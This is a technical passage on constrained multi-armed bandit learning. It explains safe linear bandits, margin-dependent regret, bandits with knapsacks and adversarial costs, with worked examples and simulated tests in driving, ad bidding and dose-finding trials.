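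### When every arm played must be safe

All of this relies on the limit applying to the mixture. In its first rounds, the learner in the three-arm example plays A more than a third of the time, at an expected cost of 0.8 per play. It couldn't play A if every arm it played had to be safe on its own.

Suppose the learner knows that B is safe but has no data on C, which is the best single safe arm (reward 0.6, cost 0.5). C's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, so playing C might break the limit, and the learner plays B instead. Because the arms are unrelated, playing B gives no information about C. The learner therefore never tests C and loses 0.1 of reward per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds. The same would happen even if C's true cost were 0. If the limit applied to the mixture instead, the learner could test C by starting with a probability of 0.375 of playing it.

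A learner that must play only safe arms needs some connection between arms, so that playing one gives information about another. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) gave an early method for this problem. One of its examples is a company that manages electricity demand and must keep the grid within its operating limits at all times. An action is a list of numbers, and both its expected loss and its cost depend linearly on the same unknown vector. The learner never sees the cost, but can infer it from the losses.

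Safe-LUCB (safe linear upper confidence bound), like Safe-PE, uses a known bound on the size of the unknown vector to identify actions small enough to be safe. The learner first plays random actions from this small safe region, which give it information about larger actions in every direction. After a fixed number of rounds, it uses the data to form a set of actions it can certify as safe. In each later round, it plays the action in this set with the lowest plausible loss, then updates the set.

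If the best action is below the limit and the learner knows the size of the gap, the regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the best action is exactly at the limit, the bound rises to order T^(2/3). In a rough calculation, this rate could come from balancing two sources of regret. A first phase of n rounds adds regret of up to order n and leaves an error of order 1/√n in the estimated limit. That error could add regret of up to order T/√n over the rest of the run. The two are equal when n is T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

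Later methods achieved regret of order √T even when the best action is at the limit, provided the learner observes the costs directly. Some adapt OPLB's larger bonus to single actions. ROFUL (restrained optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits), by Hutchinson and colleagues, avoids the larger bonus by choosing an action's direction and size separately.

1. Estimate the rewards and costs, and form both the optimistic and the pessimistic safe set.
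2. Find the action with the highest plausible reward in the optimistic set.
3. Scale this action down until it is in the pessimistic set. If a larger version is safe because of the known bound on the cost vector, use that instead.
4. Play the scaled action and update the estimates.

In the Safe-PE example, a full dose of drug P helps 80% of patients and harms 40%, a full dose of drug Q helps 50% and harms 15%, and the limit on harm is 20%. If the learner's averages match these rates but it must allow for an error of 20 percentage points in each, a full dose of P might harm only 20% and help everyone, so the learner chooses P. But a full dose might also harm 60%, so the learner gives a third of it to stay within the limit.

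Once the possible error falls to 5 points, the largest dose of P that could still be safe drops to 57% of a full dose, which would help at most 49% of patients. A full dose of Q might help 55%, so the learner switches to Q. It can give the full dose because the harm is at most 20%.

Scaling an action down has the same effect on its expected reward and cost as mixing it with an action of zero. The zero action costs nothing, so its margin equals the limit b, and a small limit therefore still slows the learner down. ROFUL's regret bound of order d√T/b matches that of methods with the larger bonus. Safe-LTS, the pessimistic method in the earlier simulation, has a weaker bound of order d^(3/2)√T.

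Hutchinson and colleagues report that ROFUL does better than methods with the larger bonus when the limit is less restrictive. This is probably because a fixed enlargement of the bonus makes the learner keep choosing poorly known actions even after the pessimistic set has grown to include good ones.

They also bound how often ROFUL chooses a wrong direction. Let Δ be the gap in reward between the best safe action and the best safe action in any other direction, which is 0.1 for the two drugs. The number of wrong choices is at most of order d² log² T / (b²Δ²). If the learner knows Δ, it can run ROFUL until it has chosen one direction more often than this bound allows for a wrong one, then keep to that direction. This reduces the regret to order d²/Δ + √T, up to logarithmic factors. The number of dimensions no longer multiplies √T, because the learner has only the size of the action left to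 learn.

### The cost of a small margin

Part of the dependence on the margin is unavoidable when the limit applies to mixtures. Suppose a clinic can do nothing, which has a reward of 0 and a known cost of 0.2, or give a treatment with a reward of 1. The limit is 0.5, and the treatment's cost is either 0.5 or 0.505. In the first case, the clinic should treat everyone, but in the second, it has to leave 1.6% of patients untreated to stay within the limit.

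Even 10,000 yes-or-no samples typically leave an error of about 0.005 in the average, so the learner can't reliably tell the two cases apart. To stay safe, it must leave 1.6% untreated in both cases. When the treatment's cost is 0.5, this loses about 164 in reward over 10,000 rounds. If doing nothing had a cost of 0.45 instead of 0.2, the learner would have to leave 9.1% untreated and lose about 909.

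In general, the learner can't detect a cost difference of order 1/√T. To guard against it, the learner has to put a weight of order 1/(m√T) on the safe option, which adds up to a loss of order √T/m over the run. Under a soft constraint, the learner could instead treat everyone and accept a violation of at most 50. The regret bounds of doubly optimistic methods therefore don't need to include a margin.

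Bollini and colleagues say that the factor of one over the margin is necessary, citing *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, which proves that the margin must appear in the regret bound of any method whose total violation grows more slowly than √T. That paper's setting also allows rewards to change arbitrarily, but the clinic example shows the same effect with fixed rewards and costs. Pacchiano and colleagues had proved only a weaker lower bound, the larger of √(KT) and 1/m² up to constants, in which the margin doesn't multiply √T.

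Zuo and Stradi state the stronger result as a lower bound of order √T/M, where M is the largest margin of any policy. OPB's regret bound contains √T/m, where m is the margin the learner knows. Since m may be much smaller than M, OPB's bound may be far above what is necessary.

Their method, MA-OPS (margin-adaptive optimistic policy search), closes this gap by first looking for a safer starting point. It uses optimistic estimates to search for a policy with a large margin and pessimistic ones to stay within the limit during the search. Suppose the learner in the three-arm example starts with one known safe arm, which has a cost of 0.49 and therefore a margin of 0.01, and has no data on B. By the mixing rule, it can start by playing B about 2% of the time. With 99% intervals and accurate averages, it can certify that B is safe after about 600 rounds, and that B's margin is at least 0.15 about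 90 rounds later. With B as the new safe arm, it can start by playing A 23% of the time instead of 2%.

Zuo and Stradi prove that this approach has regret of order √T/M + 1/(mM), up to logarithmic factors, and that no safe method can achieve a better order. A small known margin therefore adds a fixed amount of regret instead of multiplying the regret for the whole run. With m = 0.01, M = 0.3 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 3,700, compared with 100,000 for √T/m, ignoring constants and logarithms.

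## Managing budgets and changing conditions with prices

Under a budget, only the total consumption matters, so the learner can use a lot in one round and little in the next. It still has to decide whether an arm's reward justifies the resources the arm uses. Several methods do this by giving each resource a price and adjusting the prices during play.

### Bandits with knapsacks

Badanidiyuru and colleagues named this problem "bandits with knapsacks", after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. As before, there are d resources with known budgets, and time is one of them. After each play, the learner sees the arm's reward and how much of each resource it used, with every value between 0 and 1. Play stops once the total use of any resource exceeds its budget.

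In the earlier example of a shop that experiments with prices, the arms are the possible prices. Suppose the shop has 100 items to sell to 10,000 customers who arrive one at a time. Each offer uses up time, and if the customer accepts, the shop also uses up one item and receives the price as its reward.

Playing the same arm every time can be a poor choice even when all the arms look equally good. Suppose there are d arms, and each play of an arm earns a reward of 1 and uses one unit of that arm's own resource only. Each resource has a budget of B, and there are at least dB rounds. A learner that always plays the same arm earns B before its resource runs out, while one that rotates through the arms earns dB. With three arms and 1,000 units of each resource, the totals are 1,000 and 3,000.

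The best policy may depend on how much of each resource is left, so it is hard to compute even when the means are known. Badanidiyuru and colleagues therefore compare their learner's reward with T times the value of the linear programme for the best mixture, using the budgets divided by T as limits. They prove that this benchmark is at least the expected reward of any policy.

### Learning the prices

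The PrimalDualBwK algorithm looks for the arm that gives the most reward for the resources it uses. It first rescales the units so that every resource has the same budget B.

1. Play each arm once, and set the price of every resource to 1.
2. For each arm, take the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible consumption of each resource. Multiply each consumption by the resource's price and add up the results.
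3. Play the arm with the highest reward per unit of priced consumption.
4. Multiply each resource's price by (1 + ε)^ℓ, where ℓ is the lowest plausible consumption of that resource by the arm just played and ε = √(ln d / B). Return to step 2 unless a budget has run out.

In the rotation example, playing the first arm raises the price of the first resource, which makes the other arms better value. The learner therefore rotates through the arms without being explicitly programmed to.

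We can also trace the prices in the three-arm example, where A has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8, B has 0.5 and 0.2, and C has 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose there are 100 rounds and a cost budget of 50. After rescaling, each round uses 0.5 units of time, and ε is 0.118. With no noise, trying each arm once reveals every mean. The table shows the next five rounds.

| Round | Price of cost | Price of time | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Arm played |
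|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.692 | 0.714 | 0.600 | B |
| 5 | 1.023 | 1.057 | 0.668 | 0.682 | 0.577 | B |
| 6 | 1.046 | 1.118 | 0.645 | 0.651 | 0.555 | B |
| 7 | 1.069 | 1.182 | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.533 | A |
| 8 | 1.169 | 1.249 | 0.577 | 0.582 | 0.496 | B |

B uses more time than cost, so playing it raises the relative price of time until A becomes better value. Playing A has the opposite effect, and from round 7 the learner alternates between the two. It earns 69.3 over the whole run, and no policy can earn more than 70. The price of cost settles at about 0.91 times the price of time, which is the ratio of the exact Lagrange multipliers for the two budgets. The learner never plays C again but keeps it as an option.

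### Why the prices work

The proof for the noise-free case has two parts. If the prices in each round are scaled to add up to one, the best mixture's priced consumption over the run is at most B, because it uses at most B of each resource. Its total reward is OPT, so it earns at least OPT/B per unit of priced consumption. A mixture can't earn more per unit than its best arm, so the arm that the learner plays also earns at least OPT/B per unit.

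The learner's total reward is therefore at least OPT/B times its total priced consumption. The price updates keep priced consumption high by putting the most weight on the resources the learner has used most. By a standard result for such updates, total priced consumption is at least (1 − ε) times the consumption of any one resource, minus (ln d)/ε. When play stops, the learner has used about B of some resource, so its reward is at least about OPT × (1 − 2√(ln d / B)).

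With the initial trials included, the guarantee is 68% of OPT in the 100-round example, far below the 99% the learner achieves. It rises to 97.6% with 10,000 rounds and a budget of 5,000.

When rewards and consumption are noisy, the regret is at most of order

√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B),

up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of arms and B the smallest budget. If the budgets grow in proportion to T, this is at most of order √(KT). The bound uses OPT because T can be misleading when supplies are short. The shop with 100 items can earn at most 100 if no price exceeds 1, so a regret bound of √T, which is also 100, would be useless to its owner. With five possible prices and an OPT of 100, the formula gives about 45, ignoring constants and logarithms.

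The bound for PrimalDualBwK grows only logarithmically with the number of resources, d, whereas the bound for BalancedExploration grows with √d. PrimalDualBwK is also fast, because each round takes on the order of K × d calculations and doesn't require solving a linear programme.

Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order, apart from logarithmic factors. In their hard case, every arm has a reward of 1 and one arm uses slightly less of the resource than the others. For example, with four arms and a budget of 400, three arms might use one unit on half of their plays and the fourth on 45%, with no consumption on the other plays. The budget lasts for about 800 plays, or 200 per arm if the learner divides them equally. Playing only the fourth arm would allow about 89 more plays. But after 200 plays, the learner's estimate of an arm's average consumption is typically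 off by about 0.035, which is too large an error to reliably detect a difference of 0.05.

### When regret can be logarithmic

*Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) studies when a learner can achieve regret much lower than √T. It analyses UcbBwK, a 2014 method by Agrawal and Devanur that uses doubly optimistic play but holds back part of each budget to guard against running out early. With three arms, 10,000 rounds and a budget of 5,000, the paper's formula sets this reserve at 46% of the budget, falling to about 3% with a million rounds and a budget of 500,000.

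UcbBwK, with a small change to how it handles skipped rounds, has regret of order log T when there is only one resource besides time and the best policy uses a single arm, possibly skipping some rounds. In the three-arm example, whether the best policy uses a single arm depends on the budget.

| Budget for 10,000 rounds | Best policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Play B in half of the rounds and skip the rest | 2,500 |
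| 5,000 | Play A and B with probability ½ each | 7,000 |
| 9,000 | Play A in every round | 9,000 |

A single arm is best if the budget is at most 2,000 or at least 8,000. With a budget of 1,000, each unit of cost is worth 2.5 units of reward. Arm C uses 0.5 units of cost, worth 1.25 units of reward, but earns only 0.6, so its gap is the difference, 0.65. The regret bound is log T times the sum of 1/gap over all inferior arms. If the best arm's cost is very close to the budget per round, the proof gives a weaker bound based on 1/gap².

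Sankararaman and Slivkins argue that regret of order √T is essentially unavoidable if either condition fails. For such a problem, they construct two variants whose means differ from the original's by about 1/√T, and state that every method has regret of order √T on at least one variant.

The √T result is hard to reconcile with the log T bound that Li and colleagues prove for mixtures. Sankararaman and Slivkins say that other quantities in the log T bound raise it to at least √T wherever their own result applies. But suppose a learner in the three-arm example has a budget of 5,000 and already knows that it needs only A and B. It can play A whenever it has at least 0.5 of the budget left per remaining round, and B otherwise. It then uses almost exactly the whole budget and all the rounds, whatever the exact amounts A and B consume, so its expected loss doesn't grow with T. The √T result therefore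 seems more reliable for methods that plan a fixed share of the budget per round, like UcbBwK, than for methods that respond to what is left.

### Meeting a target in every round

Sankararaman and Slivkins also bound the number of rounds in which UcbBwK does badly. If the budgets grow in proportion to T, the expected reward falls more than e below the benchmark in at most about K/e² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. This matters if each round serves a different user, because a high average reward doesn't help the users who are served poorly.

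Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, set a fixed target for the expected reward in each round. In one of their examples, a cloud operator must answer 95% of requests within 100 milliseconds and has no reason to use more computing power to exceed that. Their measure, satisficing regret, adds up the shortfalls, and rewards above the target can't offset them.

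Low ordinary regret doesn't ensure low satisficing regret. When PrimalDualBwK alternates between A and B in the three-arm example, its average reward is 0.7, which matches the best mixture. But with a target of 0.65, each round of B falls 0.15 short, and the satisficing regret reaches about 750 over 10,000 rounds. If the learner instead drew A or B with equal probability in every round, each round's expected reward would be 0.7, so there would be no shortfall while the budget lasted.

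Even then, the budget may run out early by chance. If each play costs either 0 or 1, the even mixture's total cost over 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 50. The learner would lose about 40 rounds on average, and this number grows as √T.

The method of Feng and colleagues, SELECTwK, deals with both problems. It sets aside a small part of the budget, then repeats these steps in successively longer stages:

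1. Run an ordinary method for bandits with knapsacks for a while.
2. Average the mixtures that it played, and add some probability of skipping a round to save resources. This gives a candidate mixture.
3. Play the candidate for a fixed number of rounds, then keep playing it as long as its lowest plausible reward meets the target and its highest plausible consumption fits the budget. If either test fails, return to step 1.

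If the best safe mixture earns more than the target, the expected satisficing regret stays below a constant however long the run is. The constant grows as the target gets closer to the best achievable reward. If the target is out of reach, ordinary regret is of the same order as for the method SELECTwK uses in step 1, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations of a shop setting prices for a limited stock, satisficing regret levelled off when the target was attainable. When it wasn't, ordinary regret was similar to that of the step 1 method.

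### A running debt as the price

A budget for the whole run lets the learner overspend early and save later. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, study a stricter rule, under which the expected total cost so far must be within the limit at every point in the run. Their learner keeps a record of its overspending, which we can call its debt, and uses it to set the price. With one limit, it repeats these steps:

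1. Divide the debt by V_t, a number that grows as √t, to get the current price.
2. For each arm, multiply the price by the amount by which the arm's cost exceeds the limit, and subtract the result from the arm's highest plausible reward. Play the arm with the highest score.
3. Add the excess cost of the arm just played to the debt, or subtract the saving if the cost was below the limit.
4. Add a small charge that shrinks as 1/√t. If the debt is now below zero, set it to zero.

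The charge acts like a slightly lower limit. It makes the recorded debt larger than the true overspending, so the learner starts saving before it has to. The method gets its name from being optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about the limit.

Suppose the learner knows the means in the three-arm example and uses the settings from the paper's proof. At a limit of 0.5, B has a safety margin of 0.3, which gives V_t = 0.245√t and a charge of 2.45/√t. The early charges create a large debt, so the learner plays B in almost all of the first 230 rounds. It then switches between A and B to keep the price near ⅔. After 10,000 rounds, the debt is about 16 and the charges total about 486. The actual cost is therefore about 470 below the permitted total of 5,000, and the learner has lost about 313 in reward.

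The same reasoning gives the general guarantee. A high debt makes the learner choose low-cost arms, so the debt never grows faster than √t. The charges also add up to order √t, but with a larger constant, so they eventually exceed the debt and no net violation remains. The number of rounds this takes depends on the safety margin and the number of limits, but not on T. The regret is of order √t throughout.

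With one limit and a margin of 0.3, the formula in the paper guarantees zero violation only after about a million rounds. In practice the wait can be much shorter. Liu and colleagues simulated assigning patients to hospital wards to avoid readmissions, with limits on capacity, fairness and nursing. In a typical run, violations of the three kinds of limit disappeared after 32, 50 and 54 rounds. They also compared their method with OPB on the four-arm problem from the previous section, at a limit of 0.5. Both methods met the limit and theirs had much lower regret, though its settings differed from those in the proof.

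The main version also assumes that the learner sees the current cost of every arm before it chooses, which is unusual for a bandit. Liu and colleagues describe a variant for learners that see the cost only after choosing, which works if the costs have a linear structure. In that variant, the waiting time grows with log² T, so it now depends on the length of the run.

### What net violation can hide

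Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers only net violation. In the noise-free example, the learner plays A about 4,217 times in 10,000 rounds, exceeding the limit by 0.3 each time. The net violation is −470, but the positive violation is about 1,265 and grows in proportion to T.

Drawing the arms at random in the same proportions would remove this positive violation, as with the doctor who alternated strictly between two drugs. But net violation is also the same for regular alternation as for 1,000 rounds of B followed by 1,000 rounds of A. In a hospital, that second pattern could mean weeks of overcrowding after a quiet period. The debt reduces this risk because it can't fall below zero, so staying under the limit when there is no debt doesn't offset later violations. However, the guarantee itself doesn't rule out long periods above the limit.

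### When the costs can change

So far, each arm's rewards and costs have come from fixed distributions. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if costs can change arbitrarily, no method can guarantee that both regret and violation grow more slowly than T. Regret here is relative to the best fixed mixture of arms that meets the limit on average over the whole run.

For example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and there are 10,000 rounds. One arm always has a reward of 1, and an idle arm always has a reward of 0. Their costs change halfway through, in one of two ways.

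| | First half | Second half, case 1 | Second half, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the paying arm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of the idle arm | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

In case 1, the paying arm has an average cost of 0.5, so the benchmark plays it in every round. If the learner plays it n times in the first half, its regret is at least 5,000 − n. In case 2, the learner incurs a cost of at least 2,000 in the second half, even if it plays only the idle arm. Its total cost is at least n + 2,000, which exceeds the permitted 5,000 by n − 3,000.

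The learner has to choose n before it knows which case it is in. If n is 5,000, it risks a violation of 2,000, and if n is 3,000, it risks a regret of 2,000. For any n in between, the possible violation and the possible regret add up to 2,000. Both grow in proportion to the length of the run, and the idle arm's cost stays below the limit throughout, so a safety margin doesn't solve the problem.

One response is to accept a lower benchmark. Suppose some mixture stays below the limit by at least ρ in every round, and no arm exceeds the limit by more than 1. The learner could then play the best mixture with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the safe mixture otherwise, without ever breaking the limit. Earlier methods guarantee low regret relative to this fraction of the best reward, which is only 9% when the margin is 0.1. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (February 2026)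 criticises these methods because they may guarantee no more than this even when the costs change only slightly. It also notes that they typically control only net violation when costs change.

### Guarantees that depend on the amount of change

*Truly Adapting* instead gives bounds that worsen gradually as the costs change more, with the change measured by a number C. For each kind of cost, we choose the fixed list of arm costs closest to the true expected costs over the run, then add up the differences over all arms and rounds. C is the largest of these totals. It is zero if the costs never change, and 20 if one arm's expected cost is 0.4 instead of 0.2 for 100 rounds and nothing else changes. The rewards can change arbitrarily without affecting C.

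If the learner sees every arm's costs and rewards after each round, its regret and positive violation are both at most of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't need C as an input. The learner chooses from the optimistic safe set, but this set may exclude the best mixture for a while after a temporary change in costs, so the learner uses an updating rule that lets it return quickly to a mixture once it is available again.

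A bandit learner sees only the cost of the arm it played. It first plays all the arms equally for about √T rounds, then gradually adjusts its mixture within the optimistic safe set. It needs the initial exploration because, when rewards change, it may never settle on the best mixture and so may not play that mixture's arms often enough to estimate their costs. Positive violation is still of order √T + C, but the regret bound rises to √T + C√T.

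With T = 10,000 and C = 20, these formulas give about 120 for violation and 2,100 for regret, ignoring constants and logarithms. A longer exploration phase, of order T^(3/4), lowers the regret figure to about 1,200 but raises the violation figure to about 1,020. The best length depends on C, which the learner doesn't know. The regret guarantee also quickly becomes meaningless as C grows. If the arm's cost were 0.2 higher for 500 rounds instead of 100, C would be 100 and C√T would equal T.

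### Changing rewards with fixed limits

Changes in the rewards alone do much less harm, because what the learner finds out about safety stays true. Zuo and Stradi (October 2026) prove this for hard constraints in problems where each choice also affects the next situation. The losses (negative rewards) may change arbitrarily between episodes, while the costs come from fixed distributions.

The previous section's regret bound for their method, MA-OPS, already allows for these changes. For bandits, they list a 2025 method by Genalti and colleagues with regret of order √T/M, where M is the largest margin of any policy. However, its main analysis assumes that the learner already knows which policy has that margin.

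Old losses may no longer be relevant, so the learner divides each observed loss by roughly the probability of observing it, rather than relying on average losses. If it plays an arm 10% of the time, each observed loss is multiplied by about ten, which makes up for the rounds in which it didn't see that arm's loss. It then gradually shifts probability towards choices with lower losses and mixes in the safe policy as needed. The guarantee compares the learner with the best fixed safe policy over the whole run, so it doesn't ensure that the learner keeps up with every change.

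### Why permanent removal is riskier here

An arm that is correctly certified as unsafe stays unsafe when the distributions are fixed, but it may become safe when costs change. In case 1 of the earlier example, the arm that gives a reward has a cost of 1 in the first half, and a learner using 99% intervals would correctly certify it as unsafe after 11 samples. If the learner then discarded the arm, it would miss a reward of 5,000 in the second half, when the arm's cost is 0. *Truly Adapting* points out that the best mixture may also need arms that break the limit only in some rounds.

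Budgets can cause a similar loss even if conditions stay the same. Suppose two arms have rewards of 1 and 0.9, and each uses one unit of its own resource per play. Each resource has a budget of 5,000 units. The best policy uses up both resources and earns 9,500. A learner that compared only rewards would discard the second arm after 1,060 samples of each arm and earn about 5,950. Under PrimalDualBwK, the price of the first resource would rise until the second arm was better value.

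When costs change, the learner must detect the change as well as keep every arm available. PrimalDualBwK assumes fixed distributions and gives old and new samples equal weight. If it has stopped playing an arm because of its high cost, it won't detect a later fall in that cost. The bandit method in *Truly Adapting* has a similar weakness because it guarantees a trial of every arm only at the start. It may take a long time to detect that an arm's cost has fallen, and the term C√T in the regret bound accounts for this.

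## Checking a constrained learner in simulation and in use

Many of the mistakes described so far show up when a learner runs on a small simulated problem. Whoever builds the simulation sets the true means and can therefore calculate regret and constraint violation exactly. Nobody knows the true means in a live system, so it is best to look for these mistakes before deployment.

### Four test problems

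Each problem in the table has a cost limit of 0.5.

| Test | Arms (reward, cost) | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | S (0.6, 0.3), D (0.9, 0.6) | S |
| Near-limit | B (0.5, 0.2), C (0.6, 0.49) | C |
| Mixture | A (0.9, 0.8), B (0.5, 0.2), C (0.6, 0.5) | A and B, each with probability ½ |
| No safe arm | D (0.9, 0.6), F (0.3, 0.55) | Report that neither is safe |

The deceiver test is for a learner that must choose a single arm. It raises D's cost from the earlier 0.52 to 0.6, so the learner can detect that D exceeds the cost limit after 265 samples of each arm rather than 6,623. Ordinary elimination still discards S before then.

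In the near-limit test, the learner may reject C after some unlucky samples. After 100 yes-or-no samples, C's observed average cost is above the limit about 38% of the time.

The mixture test catches learners that discard B for its low reward or A for its high cost. With a limit of 0.5, it misses a learner that always samples A and B equally, because that is the best mixture at that limit. The test is therefore worth repeating with a limit of 0.6, where the best mixture plays A two-thirds of the time and equal sampling loses about 0.07 of reward per round.

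A learner that must recommend an arm even when none is safe should choose F. The designer should also check that the code keeps running when its linear programme has no solution. A further test with one barely safe arm is useful, because without it a learner that always reports that no arm is safe would pass.

### What failure looks like

The table shows how the plots change in each round after a learner has made a mistake.

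| Test | Mistake | Regret | Positive violation | Arm counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | Discards S | Falls by 0.3 | Rises by 0.1 | S stops |
| Near-limit | Discards C | Rises by 0.1 | No change | C stops |
| Mixture | Discards B and plays only C | Rises by 0.1 | No change | A and B stop |
| Mixture | Alternates strictly between A and B | Level on average | Rises by 0.15 on average | A and B grow equally |
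| No safe arm | Keeps playing D | Undefined | Rises by 0.1 | F stops |

If regret starts to rise in a straight line when an arm's count stops growing, the learner has probably discarded an arm it needs. A count can also stop growing without causing a problem. In the mixture test, C's count should almost stop growing, but regret then levels off. The designer can confirm the diagnosis by solving the linear programme without the missing arm. Without B, the best reward falls from 0.7 to 0.6, which matches regret's slope of 0.1.

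On a plot of regret, a straight line can be hard to tell from a gentle curve. Between 5,000 and 10,000 rounds, regret proportional to the number of rounds T doubles, while regret proportional to √T rises by 41%. A learner that explores at a fixed rate also has a straight regret line, but all its arm counts keep growing.

In the deceiver test, regret falls after the mistake, so the result would look excellent without the violation plot. A plot of net violation alone can also mislead. If net violation stays flat while positive violation rises, as when a learner alternates strictly between A and B, rounds under the limit are cancelling out rounds over it. In the no-safe-arm test, positive violation rises by at least 0.05 per round whatever the learner does, so only a steeper rise counts against the learner.

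Averages over many runs can hide failures. If a learner discards C in 38% of runs of the near-limit test, average regret rises by about 0.04 per round, but regret in each run either levels off or rises by 0.1 per round. Plotting individual runs or counting the bad ones helps reveal these failures. For simulated drug trials, *An adaptive gBOIN design with shrinkage boundaries for phase I dose-finding trials* reports, among other measures, the percentage of trials in which a large share of patients, such as more than 60% or 80%, received too high a dose.

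### Learning driving preferences

Lindner and colleagues tested a learner on arms with costs close to the limit, including a deceiver, which is an unsafe arm with a higher reward than the best safe arm. The learner is given the rewards but not the costs, and may try unsafe arms as long as its final choice is safe. In one version, the limit is 1, the best safe arm has a reward and cost of 0.95, and the deceiver has a reward and cost of 1.05. Nine other arms have zero reward and zero cost, and trying them gives no information about these two.

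ACOL (adaptive constraint learning) concentrates on arms that could still be the best safe choice. It stops sampling an arm once it has certified that the arm is safe or unsafe, or that a better arm is safe. Adding irrelevant arms didn't increase the number of samples ACOL needed, but it did increase the number needed by equal sampling and by a method that reduced uncertainty about all the arms.

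They also tested a learner that plays the highest-reward arm among those it has certified as safe. It got stuck in every test except one built for it, where ten arms lay evenly spaced along a line and each gave information about the others. Even there it was particularly slow. The learner is adapted from methods by Amani and colleagues and others, which assume a continuous range of actions, so the result doesn't show that the original methods fail under their own assumptions.

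In the driving task, the arms are ready-made controllers for a simulated car on a three-lane road. The reward depends on how closely the car keeps to a target speed. The cost is a weighted sum of faults such as leaving the road, driving backwards and getting too close to other cars. Lindner and colleagues compared a limit on this cost with a penalty in three situations:

- the original task
- a new goal, which was to pull over to the right
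- the original goal, but with three vehicles blocking the road.

The explicit limit worked in all three situations without adjustment, whereas the penalty needed a different weight in each. With the original weight, the car failed to pull over when that was the goal, and tried to drive between the vehicles blocking the road. In every situation, the smallest weight found to keep the car within the limit gave a lower reward than the explicit limit.

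ACOL needed about 100,000 yes-or-no answers to find the best controller when its confidence intervals were wide enough for its guarantee to hold. Narrower intervals removed the guarantee but reduced the number of answers to about 1,000, and the learner still chose correctly in the tests. The answers came from a formula whose weights the researchers had chosen. The experiment therefore supports using limits rather than penalties when preferences fit such a formula, but it doesn't show how well the method works with inconsistent answers from real drivers.

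### Choosing bidding strategies

An advertiser may need to find only a few strategies that meet its targets, and can then test those for longer. In *Feasible Bidding Strategies through Pure-Exploration Bandits*, Katz-Samuels and Bagherjeiran (2019) searched for such strategies among 144 ways of bidding in online advertising auctions. A strategy was acceptable if it improved on a baseline in both the cost per thousand adverts shown and the share of adverts users clicked.

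An earlier method, MD-APT, tries to classify every arm, so it spends most of its samples on arms close to a limit. A later method, MD-APT-ANY, first looks for arms that are well within the limits. If it doesn't find enough, it halves the required distance from the limits and tries again.

In one simulated problem, 50 arms miss a threshold of 0.5 by 0.00001 on each of five measures, and 50 others exceed it by 0.1. By the Hoeffding formula, classifying an arm on one measure with 99% confidence takes about 26 billion samples for a near miss and 265 for a good arm. A learner that needs only five good arms can leave the near misses unclassified.

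Katz-Samuels and Bagherjeiran report a 46% relative improvement in the probability of error over MD-APT on the bidding data. The advantage may be smaller with few arms. They report that equal sampling did best in a test with five treatments from the arthritis trial, which contradicts their claim elsewhere that their methods had the lowest error in every experiment.

The bidding data came from a 2013 competition. The strategies didn't bid in live auctions, so the 46% improvement doesn't show how they would perform if other bidders reacted to them.

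### Finding a dose

In an early cancer trial, doctors often look for the maximum tolerated dose, the dose whose rate of serious side effects is closest to a target such as 30%. A higher dose normally causes more side effects, so results at one dose are evidence about the others. The learner can therefore start with the lowest dose and avoid the highest ones without testing them, which it could not do if the arms were unrelated.

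The traditional 3+3 design gives the lowest dose to three patients. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the dose goes up only if there are no further cases. Otherwise the trial stops and the doctors recommend the previous dose. The continual reassessment method (CRM) instead fits a curve to all the results. As *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* explains, it gives the next group the dose whose estimated side-effect rate is closest to the target.

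In *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019) compared these designs with Thompson sampling, which picks each dose with the probability that it is the best given the data. They simulated 2,000 trials of up to 36 patients in each of nine scenarios. The table shows one scenario, in which the six doses have side-effect rates of 10%, 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 75%, so the third dose is correct.

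| Design | Trials recommending the correct dose | Patients given a higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 30.8% | Not reported |
| CRM | 60.6% | 26.4% |
| Thompson sampling | 58.5% | 28.5% |
| TS_A (restricted to doses that seem acceptable) | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Thompson sampling that ignores the dose order | 26.8% | 39.8% |

Ignoring the order more than halved the accuracy of Thompson sampling and exposed more patients to high doses. TS_A recommended the correct dose more often than CRM in five of the nine scenarios, though by only 0.1 percentage points in two of them, and its average accuracy across all nine was about two points lower. Its advantage is that it gave fewer patients too high a dose in every scenario where overdosing was possible.

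Aziz and colleagues advise against using elimination in dose-finding trials. They adapted sequential halving, which tests all the remaining doses equally and then discards the half furthest from the target. With six doses and 300 patients, 16 people would receive the highest dose in the first phase. They call this highly unethical unless doctors already know that none of the doses is extreme. Constrained-SR has the same drawback because it also begins by sampling every arm equally.

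They also simulated trials that consider whether the drug works, with a 35% limit on side effects. When all six doses exceeded the limit, TS_A stopped without a recommendation in 99.5% of trials, compared with 90.1% for MTA-RA, an existing design. In another scenario, where the only safe doses barely worked, unrestricted Thompson sampling recommended an unsafe dose in about 22% of trials and TS_A in about 4%.

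### A larger trial of the same problem

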